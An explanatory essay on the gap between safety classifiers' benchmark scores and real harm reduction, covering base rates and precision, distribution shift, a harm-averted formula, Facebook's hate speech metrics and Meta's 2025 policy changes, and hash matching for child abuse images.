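# The gap between benchmark results of safety classifiers and real-world harm reduction

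## What safety classifiers do and what their test scores mean

A safety classifier is a program that scores content, accounts or people for a kind of harm, so that somebody can act on those above a cut-off. Social media companies run safety classifiers on posts, AI companies on chatbot conversations, and hospitals on patient records. Developers usually judge these tools by a benchmark, a fixed set of examples already labelled "harmful" or "harmless". But organisations deploy them to reduce harms such as fraud, suicide or abuse. If a tool flags 95% of the harmful examples on its test, how much does it reduce harm in use?

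The 95% alone is not enough to answer that. Much of the answer depends on what happens after the program produces its score, and some depends on what happens in places where the program never runs.

### From a score to an action

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a recent classifier from the AI company Reflection. Iris reads a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, and returns fourteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in the company's policy, such as fraud, self-harm and chemical weapons. It flags an item when a score is above a set threshold. The default is 0.5, but Ovalle and colleagues tell teams to treat that as a starting point and choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations. A lower threshold flags more of the harmful items but also more of the harmless ones.

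Platforms decide separately what happens after a classifier flags something. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied the system that Facebook applies to comments that threaten or incite violence. Facebook hides a comment if its score passes one threshold. If the score passes a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment immediately and warns the writer. But other systems exempt some comments that score above a threshold, and user reports can lead to the removal of comments that score below it.

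A detector is a safety classifier that recognises one kind of content, such as deepfakes or AI-written text. Most detectors have to guess from traces in the content. Detecting a watermark is easier, because a watermark is a hidden signal that the maker of an AI system puts into its output, and the detector only has to test for that signal. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's watermark detector decides. The detector scores the new image and compares the result with the scores of *n* images known to carry no watermark. If *k* of those score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1). An operator who declares a watermark only when the p-value is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most about one in a thousand unmarked images, as long as the comparison images resemble the incoming ones. A second test runs the same comparison against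 images that do carry the watermark, and the detector can abstain when the two tests together give no clear answer.

This gives a very low error rate on the narrow question of whether an image carries Google's watermark. An image from another company's generator has no Google watermark, so "no watermark found" is the correct result even though the image is AI-made. Gowal and colleagues themselves distinguish establishing provenance (where a file came from) from detecting AI content in general. A positive result also doesn't mean that the image is harmful. The same limits apply to provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made (C2PA is the main standard). Websites and apps also often strip this metadata by accident.

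### Recall, false positives, precision and AUC

Recall is the share of harmful items that the tool flags. Doctors call it sensitivity, and engineers often call it the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. All three change when the threshold changes.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is meant to measure performance without depending on a single threshold. It is the probability that the tool scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Another common summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold.

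Summary scores like these can hide differences that matter to a buyer. On Reflection's own benchmark, Iris and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had almost the same F1 on users' requests, 88.8% against 88.5%. Ovalle and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of harmless requests. At those thresholds, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for a threshold in between, and raising the threshold to remove false positives also removes many true ones. Reflection was testing its own product on its own test set, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the point about F1 doesn't depend on which model did better.

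### When harm is rare

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, and differences in it are the main reason a classifier's results in deployment look different from its results in a test. If 0.1% of a million posts are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged posts are harmful, which is a precision of just under 9%.

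In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, the same tool has a precision of 99%. To reach even 50% precision on the million posts with recall held at 95%, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

Benchmarks tend to contain a large share of harmful examples. Of the 3,195 requests in Reflection's test set, 1,479 (46%) are harmful. At the 5% false-positive limit, about 93% of Iris's flags on that set are correct. With the same recall and false positive rate, about 1.6% of its flags would be correct in traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful. A rate of one in a thousand is plausible. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, across eight languages and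 four English-speaking countries, and found that hate speech made up 0.7% of posts on average.

Whether 9% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. It may be quite good for a team of reviewers, who read 10,940 posts instead of a million and find harmful posts 87 times as often as they would in the full set. It would be far too low for automatic deletion, because about 91% of the deleted posts would be harmless. Reviewers may also stop responding if too many alarms are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network with a million log records a day, about twenty of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real,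 and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would bother to respond, though this was his judgement and not an experimental result.

Small errors in the false positive rate matter for the same reason. *ConformalGuard* (2026) has an example of an e-mail filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750, but the filter's score on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad messages would hardly change.

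### When the test differs from the field

When the true rate differs from the test result, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build and test a tool and the data it processes in use. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on one stream of e-mail can give a higher rate on another.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well classifiers that spot malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, work on unfamiliar datasets. He pooled 18 datasets. In the standard procedure, developers train on part of the pool and test on the rest, so every dataset appears in both parts. This gave an AUC of 0.996, which means a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one in about one pair in 250. He then left out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, which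 means a harmless prompt outscored a harmful one in about one pair in 11. The AUC was higher in the standard procedure partly because several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style while learning little about attacks. A separate program that Fomin trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

AUC also understates how much performance a classifier loses on new data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that when detectors of AI-written text move from one benchmark to another, their recall at a 1% false positive rate falls much more than their AUC. Recall at that rate is the measure that matters to a school or a publisher, which must keep false accusations rare.

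The drop from tests to a random day of tweets is even steeper. Tonneau and colleagues scored publicly available hate speech models by average precision, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. The models averaged 87.2% on a suite of purpose-written test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of the drop is again due to the base rate, because average precision falls when harmful items get rarer even if the model sorts them just as well. But the models also confused tweets that were only offensive with hateful ones, a mistake that had largely not shown up on the test sentences. Offensive tweets made up about a third of the fifty top-scoring tweets in the average sample.

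Definitions of harmful content, like data, differ between benchmarks and real-world use. When Ovalle and colleagues had two AI models check the labels in ten public benchmark sets against Reflection's policy, both models disagreed with the original label on about 16% of the items. A classifier that matches a benchmark's labels can therefore still misapply the rules of the company that runs it. Many models now score above 95% on several of those public sets, but none that the team tested reached 90% on Reflection's harder set, so a score of 95% may reflect the age of the test as much as the quality of the classifier.

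### From a score to harm averted

Suppose that the recall in use is known. There is still a good deal of ground between a correct flag and a person who comes to no harm, and it helps to write the steps as a product:

share of harm averted = coverage × field recall × action rate × effect of the action × (1 − displacement)

Health researchers have reasoned this way for years. The *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation* lists five elements that determine how well a treatment works in a community, and only one of them is diagnostic accuracy, the closest equivalent of a classifier's test score. In *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015) cite earlier work in which a drug with 98% efficacy was only about 38% effective in a real health system. For their own estimates, they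 multiply the chances that a feverish child reaches care, gets the right drug, finishes the course and is cured, and the results range from 8% to 72% across 43 African countries. They assumed that each drug works equally well everywhere, so the variation comes from the rest of the system.

Coverage is the share of harmful events that pass through a place where the tool runs. A filter on one company's chatbot does not cover what people do with another company's. Field recall is recall on the harmful items that the tool processes in actual use. Benchmark recall serves as an estimate of it and is usually too high. The action rate is the share of correct flags that lead to any intervention. Flags that sit in a queue until the money has left the account, or that a tired reviewer dismisses, do not count as leading to an intervention.

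The effect of the action is the share of acted-on events in which the intervention prevents the harm. This share can vary even when the classifier is the same. Facebook used one threshold for hiding comments and another for deleting them, and Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West found that deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, while hiding one had small effects that they could not distinguish from zero. Estimating the effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. The researchers compared comments just above a threshold with comments just below it, which are nearly alike except in what Facebook did to them. Randomised trials can also provide this estimate, and regular sampling of what users see can at least show whether the total amount of harm is changing.

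Displacement is the share of prevented harm that reappears through another tool, account or platform. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, in January 2021, activity on similar sites rose so much that the total was higher during the shutdown than before it. But the attack on the US Capitol happened that month, and interest in such sites might have risen anyway. To account for this, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people who had been using other fringe sites. Among desktop users, the shutdown cut the chance of visiting Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points and raised the chance of visiting one of the other sites by 10.9 points. The net change across all the sites was small and not statistically significant,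 so displacement was roughly complete.

Harmful activity that is blocked in one place may only partly move elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) found that two communities banned by Reddit became less active on the sites they moved to, although signs of toxicity rose among the members of one. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of physical and situational crime prevention and found that displacement was the exception and was usually smaller than the gain. It is unclear how far this applies online, where moving takes a few clicks.

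Here is the product with invented numbers, starting from 1,000 harmful events.

| Step | Invented value | Events remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The event passes through a place where the tool runs | 0.6 | 600 |
| The tool flags it | 0.7 | 420 |
| Someone acts on the flag | 0.5 | 210 |
| The action prevents the harm | 0.8 | 168 |
| The harm does not reappear elsewhere | 0.6 | 101 |

The tool averts about 10% of the harm. If its recall were 95%, as on the benchmark, instead of 70%, it would avert about 14%. Even a perfect classifier would avert less than 15%. The original classifier would avert more, 16%, if people acted on 80% of its correct flags instead of 50%.

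The same five factors apply to every deployed tool in the following sections, from hate speech filters to sepsis alarms. The question for each tool is which of these factors anyone has measured, since an unmeasured factor may not be zero.

### Where the formula falls short

The factors are not independent. *A systems approach to assessing complexity in health interventions* (Karim, Cobos Munoz and colleagues, 2020) treats the steps of a health programme as conditional probabilities, each applying only to the cases that got through the step before. Multiplying the factors is sound if they are defined this way. In practice, the numbers come from different studies of different populations, and changing one changes the others. Suppose the team in the invented example lowers its threshold and field recall rises from 70% to 85%, but the extra false alarms overload the reviewers and the action rate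 drops from 50% to 35%. The harm averted then falls from about 10% to under 9%. The product also counts every event equally, even though a tool that catches the clumsy offenders may well be missing the worst ones.

Deterrence has the opposite effect, because it can avert harm that no tool flagged, and the formula doesn't count comments that were never written. In the Facebook study, people whose comments Facebook had deleted gradually went back to commenting about as much as before, but fewer of their later comments broke the rules. In threads with 20 comments or fewer, the other participants broke fewer rules too. However, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook hid or deleted later comments, so someone who had merely learned to phrase a threat in a way that scores lower would also appear to break fewer rules.

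The formula leaves out false flags, which also do harm. In the example of the million posts, a platform that deleted everything the tool flagged would take down more than ten harmless posts for each harmful one. When a flag means an accusation of cheating or a call to the police, one mistake can harm a person far more than losing a post would. This harm needs to be counted separately and weighed against the share of harm the tool prevents.

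## Hate speech detection on Facebook

In 2016 Facebook learned of most hate speech from user reports. It then built classifiers to find such posts before users reported them, and since 2020 it has published an estimate of how often people see hate speech on the site. Few companies have published such an estimate over several years, so Facebook is an unusual case in which classifiers can be compared with an outcome. People have long disagreed about how to interpret that outcome, because by late 2021 three very different figures for the same system were in circulation: 97%, 3–5% and 0.05%.

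### Three numbers for one system

Facebook's proactive rate is the share of the hate speech it removes that its own systems found before any user reported it. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) reports that the rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% three years later. The calculation leaves out hateful posts that nobody finds, so a platform that misses nearly all hate speech can still have a proactive rate close to 100%. The rate therefore doesn't measure recall, although it is easy to mistake for it. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, put the rate at over 97% in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) and conceded that it doesn't show what the company misses.

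In mid-2019, a senior Facebook engineer estimated that the company's automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team at the company put the share at 3–5%. Frances Haugen, a data scientist, copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021, and the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that autumn. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries part of the Journal's story.

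It is not quite clear what these percentages measure. The Journal describes them as shares of views. Haugen's complaints to the US financial regulator, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* summarises, quote the 2019 figure as a share of the hate speech on the platform. They also quote another document that puts deletions at under 5% of all hate speech posted. If the engineers counted views that had already happened, a post that Facebook deleted within seconds would add almost nothing to the total, so the estimate would mostly leave out the views that a fast classifier prevented. Still, every version of the estimate is in the low single digits.

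The 0.05% is the prevalence of hate speech, the share of all views on Facebook that are of hate speech. Reviewers estimate it by labelling a sample of what users saw. YouTube publishes a similar rate for videos.

An invented example shows how all three can be true. In one month, users of a small platform write 10,000 hateful posts, and the platform removes 400. Its classifier found 388 of those before anyone complained, and users reported the other 12. The hateful posts get 50,000 of the platform's 100 million views that month.

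| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 388 / 400 | 97% |
| Share of hate speech removed | 400 / 10,000 | 4% |
| Prevalence | 50,000 / 100,000,000 | 0.05% |

Each number can also change independently of the others. If the platform stopped reading user reports, it would remove 388 posts, all found by machine, and its proactive rate would rise to 100% while slightly more hate speech stayed up. According to the Journal, Facebook did something similar in 2019 when it cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the classifiers look more successful in the public statistics. Prevalence can mislead too. If users of the invented platform watched an extra 100 million cat videos, total views would double and prevalence would halve, even though people saw as much hate speech as before.

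Rosen responded to the leak by arguing that removals are the wrong thing to count. Facebook deletes a post automatically only when the classifier's confidence is very high, because a lower threshold would remove more posts by people describing or condemning abuse. When confidence is lower, Facebook can show the post to fewer people, send it to a reviewer, or stop recommending the group it came from. The internal estimates do leave out everything Facebook did short of removal. If removal is the only action that counts, they roughly correspond to field recall multiplied by the action rate, while the proactive rate doesn't correspond to any factor in the product.

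### Prevalence from 2020 to 2026

Facebook's first published estimate of hate speech prevalence, for July to September 2020, was 0.10–0.11% of views, or ten to eleven in every 10,000. Three quarters later, the estimate was about 0.05%. In November 2021, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported that prevalence had fallen for the fourth quarter in a row, and by more than half within a year.

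Rosen credited better technology and changes to the News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each user. On Twitter he attributed the "vast majority" of the drop to the company's efforts. That may be right, but he didn't estimate what would have happened without them. The first measured quarter also ended five weeks before a US presidential election, when political abuse may have been unusually common. Deletion can't explain much of the drop if the internal estimates are roughly correct. If deletions rose from 2% of hate speech in 2019 to 5% in 2021, the amount left on the site would shrink by about 3%. Views of it would fall by a similar amount, unless the deleted posts would have been far more popular than the rest. Most of the drop must then have come from showing hateful posts to fewer people, or from causes outside the company's control.

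The *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) from Meta, formerly Facebook, records that the accounting firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated. EY judged the figures against specified criteria, so its opinion gives some assurance that Meta followed its own method, but much less that the method measures what matters about hate speech.

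Another complaint about the measure concerned scale. The day after the first estimate appeared, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that daily users see more than half a trillion hateful posts a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). This is compatible with Facebook's figure, since 0.1% of some 500 trillion views is half a trillion. The Axios headline *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) is a misreading, because prevalence counts views, not people. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who scrolls past a thousand posts will see one hateful post on average.

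Platformer's *Facebook's hate speech blind spot* makes the other complaint, that an average can hide real harms. Prevalence is 0.05% if every user sees one hateful post in 2,000 views, but also if 99% of users see none and the remaining 1% see one in every 20 views. The documents in Haugen's complaints suggest enforcement was very uneven. Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim material in those languages. One internal study called the action rate for hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low". A separate programme shielded prominent accounts from most enforcement in 2020, and Facebook was reviewing less than 10% of the content the programme covered.

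Reported prevalence has changed little since then. A Meta spokesman said in June 2026 that the prevalence of hateful conduct, Meta's current term for hate speech, did not increase throughout 2025. Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to June 2026, describes prevalence as consistent in most areas, with nudity and graphic violence as the two exceptions. By Meta's account, exposure to hate speech fell steeply in the first year of measurement and has not risen since 2024. But Meta changed both its rules and its enforcement in the middle of the period of little reported change.

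### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped using classifiers to look for most kinds of violation. Meta still proactively removes content mainly for severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and relies largely on user reports for the rest.

Meta took action on 5.8 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and on 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that in July 2026 an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation of the fall. He replied that he didn't know and didn't want to speculate, but he defended the change to waiting for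 reports before enforcing. He said that after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Jewish users had told him that Meta was removing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism, and that waiting for reports leads to fewer such mistakes. He accepted that Meta may leave some content up because nobody reports it.

Meta presents the change as a success. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by half while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes, and the removal figures support this. Between the same two quarters, hate speech removals fell by 41% and spam removals by 50%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). If the share of wrong removals had stayed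 the same, the number of mistakes would still have fallen by nearly half. The comparison is rough, because the removal figures are worldwide while the mistakes were counted only in the United States, and Meta didn't explain how it counted them. Meta has since begun to publish precision, which averaged around 91% across all its rules on Facebook at the end of June 2026. That figure is more useful, but there is no equivalent from before the change.

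Meta cut removals by 79% and prevalence stayed flat, perhaps because the removals had done little to reduce exposure. Suppose that in late 2024 Facebook was still deleting about 5% of hate speech, the higher internal estimate from 2021. Cutting those deletions by 79% would leave about 4% more hate speech on the site, which would raise a prevalence of 0.05% to 0.052%. Meta reports prevalence to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, so the change would not show. On this reading, Meta's claim is true, but the classifiers it switched off had been preventing little exposure to hate speech.

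Other evidence suggests that abuse did increase. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) adds that comments inciting violence against President Trump surged, and includes Meta's reply that its own prevalence figures showed no increase. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta also questioned the group's conclusions, but said it couldn't comment fully without a detailed review. Both findings could be correct. CCDH focused mainly on threats to US politicians, and abusive comments on politicians' posts could quadruple without noticeably changing a worldwide average across everything people view.

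A company that waits for users to report hate speech has to act on those reports. In April 2026, the ADL announced that Instagram, which Meta also owns, had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that ADL researchers had reported to it. The ADL chose the posts and judged them by its own standards, and the result may not apply to Facebook.

### A moving definition

Reviewers label the sampled views according to the rules in force, so a change in the rules changes prevalence even if nothing on the site changes. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 views are of hate speech under the old rules, and 10 of those 50 are of posts that the new rules allow. Reported prevalence drops from 0.05% to 0.04% when the rules change. If a later report puts it at 0.05% again, the trend looks stable, but views of the posts that are still banned have risen by a quarter, and under the old rules the figure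 would be at least 0.06%. The actual shift in January 2025 could be larger or smaller than in this example. Meta could measure it by having reviewers label one sample under both sets of rules, but the overview of its newest report contains no such comparison.

Facebook had earlier widened its definition of hate speech. When Kantor announced the first prevalence estimate in 2020, the company had recently banned Holocaust denial, blackface and stereotypes about Jews controlling the world. A wider definition raises measured prevalence, so the later fall came despite any increase from these bans.

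Labelling can also change without any change in the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in measured graphic violence on Facebook to better training of the people who label the samples. Late in 2025, new training and review procedures likewise produced an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company would use AI tools to help measure prevalence from its next reports onwards, which may again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. This also creates a new risk that, if similar models both enforce the rules and measure violations, they may misclassify the same post, and the error would then appear in neither the enforcement nor the prevalence figures.

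Careful people disagree about what counts as hate speech even when they apply the same rules. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's hardest decisions, found hate speech against refugees in a deepfake that Meta had decided to leave up. Every view of that video in a prevalence sample would count as hateful by the Board's judgement but harmless by Meta's.

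### What deleting a comment does

Prevalence can't show what a classifier caused, because too much else changes from one quarter to the next. A randomised experiment could, but the platform would have to leave some people's threats up on purpose, and malicious users might exploit that. As a substitute, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the way Facebook enforces its rule against violence and incitement. That rule is separate from the hate speech rule and has its own classifier, so the results apply to hate speech only by analogy. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, which supplied the data.

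The researchers studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English on 1.5 million posts between June and August 2022. For each person, they found the first comment whose score fell within 0.05 of the threshold for deletion, then counted how many of that person's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each thread, then repeated both analyses at the lower threshold, where Facebook only hides comments.

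A regression discontinuity design estimates the effect of deletion by comparing comments just above and just below the score at which Facebook deletes them. Comparing all deleted comments with all surviving ones would not isolate this effect, because people who write threats differ from people who don't in ways that also affect what they write next. Near the threshold, these differences almost disappear. If Facebook deleted at a score of 0.90 (an invented value), comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 would be about equally hostile, as would their authors. Quirks of wording determine which side of the threshold a comment lands on, and users can't aim just below it because they can't see the score. If later behaviour changes abruptly exactly at the threshold, deletion is the only plausible reason.

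At Facebook the design is "fuzzy", because crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion without making it certain. The researchers therefore divided one jump by the other:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the chance of deletion

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 per person. This result applies only to comments near the threshold whose deletion depended on crossing it.

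The team checked the assumption in several ways. They found no pile-up of comments just below the line, which would have suggested that people were gaming the score. They also ran the whole analysis on behaviour before the comment, which a later deletion can't have affected, and found no jumps. The table gives the main results. Violations are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Action and group | Change in violations | 95% interval |
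|---|---|---|
| Deletion, threads with up to 20 comments | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Deletion, longer threads | +2.27 | −3.02 to +7.56 |
| Deletion, first offenders, 7 days | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Deletion, first offenders, 28 days | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
| Deletion, repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.07 |
| Hiding, first offenders, 7 days | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

Deletion roughly halved first offenders' violations in the following week, from an average of 0.23 among those just below the deletion threshold. In short threads, it cut further violations by about 60%, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of the reduction in threads remained when the researchers left out the original commenter.

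Part of the fall came from people writing less. In short threads, deletion reduced the number of later comments from about 28 to about 15. Violations fell proportionally more, from about 5% of later comments to about 4%. Among first offenders, the drop in commenting was no longer statistically significant after three weeks, while the drop in violations persisted. The violation counts are cumulative, and the gap stops widening after the third week, which suggests that people restrain themselves for a few weeks and don't commit extra violations afterwards, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. For repeat offenders, the effect combines deletion with a one-day suspension from posting, and it was not significant at 21 days.

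The two null results in the table differ in precision. In longer threads, the interval is so wide that deletion might have prevented three violations or provoked seven, so we can conclude very little about them. The result for hiding is based on more than 700,000 people and is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about a tenth of that of deletion. Hiding a comment at that threshold therefore does very little to change its author's behaviour in the following week, although it still keeps other people from seeing the comment. If anything, the figures for deletion understate its effect, because comments just below the deletion threshold were already eligible for hiding, so the researchers were comparing deletion with a milder sanction.

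Neither the proactive rate nor the internal estimates include the later violations that a deletion deters. But the Facebook team that estimated in March 2021 that 3–5% of hate speech was removed also estimated that the company's systems removed only 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Even a strong deterrent effect per deletion prevents few violations overall when so little of this content is deleted. If deleting hate speech also deters later violations, Meta lost some of that deterrence when it reduced removals in 2025.

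### Exposure is not injury

Even a perfectly accurate prevalence series would count only views of hate speech. It would give a view by someone in the group under attack the same weight as a view by someone who enjoys the post, and a stale insult the same weight as a call to burn down a neighbour's house. No published series reports prevalence alongside assaults, threats, anxiety or other harm to the people targeted.

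Amnesty International has instead started with places where people were in danger. In 2022 it concluded that Facebook had amplified hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, before the massacres there (PBS News, *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar*, 2022). Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence in the country. Amnesty International USA's *Hungary* (2026) similarly argues that the risks from anti-LGBTI content were foreseeable and well documented, and that Meta did not act on them adequately.

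Investigations like these can establish that hatred was present, that people were at risk and that the company had warning. They can't show how many attacks a better classifier would have prevented, because no one can observe what would have happened in Myanmar if Facebook had had one. Meta's headline figure for the prevalence of hate speech is a single global number. To estimate how many attacks could have been prevented, researchers would need prevalence by country and month, under one fixed definition, along with local records of attacks.

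## Matching and reporting child sexual abuse images

Facebook estimates how much hate speech people see by sampling content views, but nearly all published figures for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) count only what companies detected, and much of the material passes through private messages. The main detection tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft has offered for over 15 years. Tests put its false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, so false alarms can't easily explain weak results in the field.

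### Fingerprints and lists

PhotoDNA checks whether an image is a copy of one that somebody has already identified as abuse, without analyzing what the image shows. This technique is called hash matching. A hash is a string of numbers that a program computes from a file. It identifies the file like a fingerprint, and nobody can recreate the image from it.

In the United States, companies report suspected abuse to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to a list for technology companies. A platform that uses the list computes the hash of each upload and looks for a match.

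A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash barely changes when someone resizes the image or applies a filter. A very simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then records 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving 64 digits. Saving the picture at a lower quality might change two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The program declares a match if the number of differing digits is below a limit, say six. PhotoDNA is more elaborate, but it also matches similar hashes as well as identical ones. Raising the limit catches more of the heavily edited copies but also wrongly matches more innocent images.

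Hash matching can't find an image that isn't on the list, such as a new photograph or AI-generated image. To find those, companies need classifiers trained to recognize abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using hash matching for known images and a classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety non-profit, for potentially new ones in users' uploads. Other classifiers look for grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child for sexual purposes. They score the text of a conversation for suspicious patterns, and human moderators review conversations that score above a threshold.

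### Five error rates that don't compare

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the published error rates. Almost all come from the companies that make or run the tools.

| Tool | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, known images | False positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion | Tests, cited in 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop it |
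| Google, hash matching, 2024 | 0.54% of flags wrong (10 of 1,834) | Google's human reviewers |
| Meta, all its tools, 2024 | 0.12% of actions reversed (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Successful appeals by users |
| Thorn, image classifier | 99% precision, 0.1% false positive rate | Thorn's own figures |
| Yubo, new images and grooming, 2024 | 13% of flags wrong | Yubo's moderators |

The PhotoDNA figure is the share of harmless images that are falsely matched. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024, so at that rate it would expect about one false match every five years. Google's figure is the share of flags that were errors, and some of its ten errors may come from a wrong entry on a list or a disagreement between reviewers.

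Meta's figure is harder to interpret because it counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct. Users appealed about 76,900 decisions in 2024 and won 2.3% of the appeals. LinkedIn reported a 0% error rate for 2023, which it calculated from zero reversals and zero appeals.

Thorn's two numbers can both be true only if at least 9% of the test images are abuse material. Microsoft identified about 2.7 items per million as CSAM in 2024. At that rate, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce around 370 false flags for every correct one, even if it caught every abuse image. The true share of abuse images is probably higher than Microsoft's figure, but a company would still need to set a much stricter threshold or run the classifier only on accounts it already suspects.

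Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reports 87% accuracy, but the figure is precision, the share of flags that were correct. The year before, 20% of its flags were wrong. The Commission also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, in which machine learning methods for detecting grooming reached 92% accuracy. Neither figure measures how many grooming conversations a deployed tool misses. None of the five companies that reported to the Commission gave recall, so even for hash matching, the public evidence covers false alarms but not missed images.

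### What happens to a report

US law requires companies to report suspected abuse to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list, which contained 12.1 million hashes. Just over 300 companies sent reports that year, and five of them sent more than 75% of the reports.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of companies' reports didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had described the same problem in 2024. Many platforms sent reports with little information, and police struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger.

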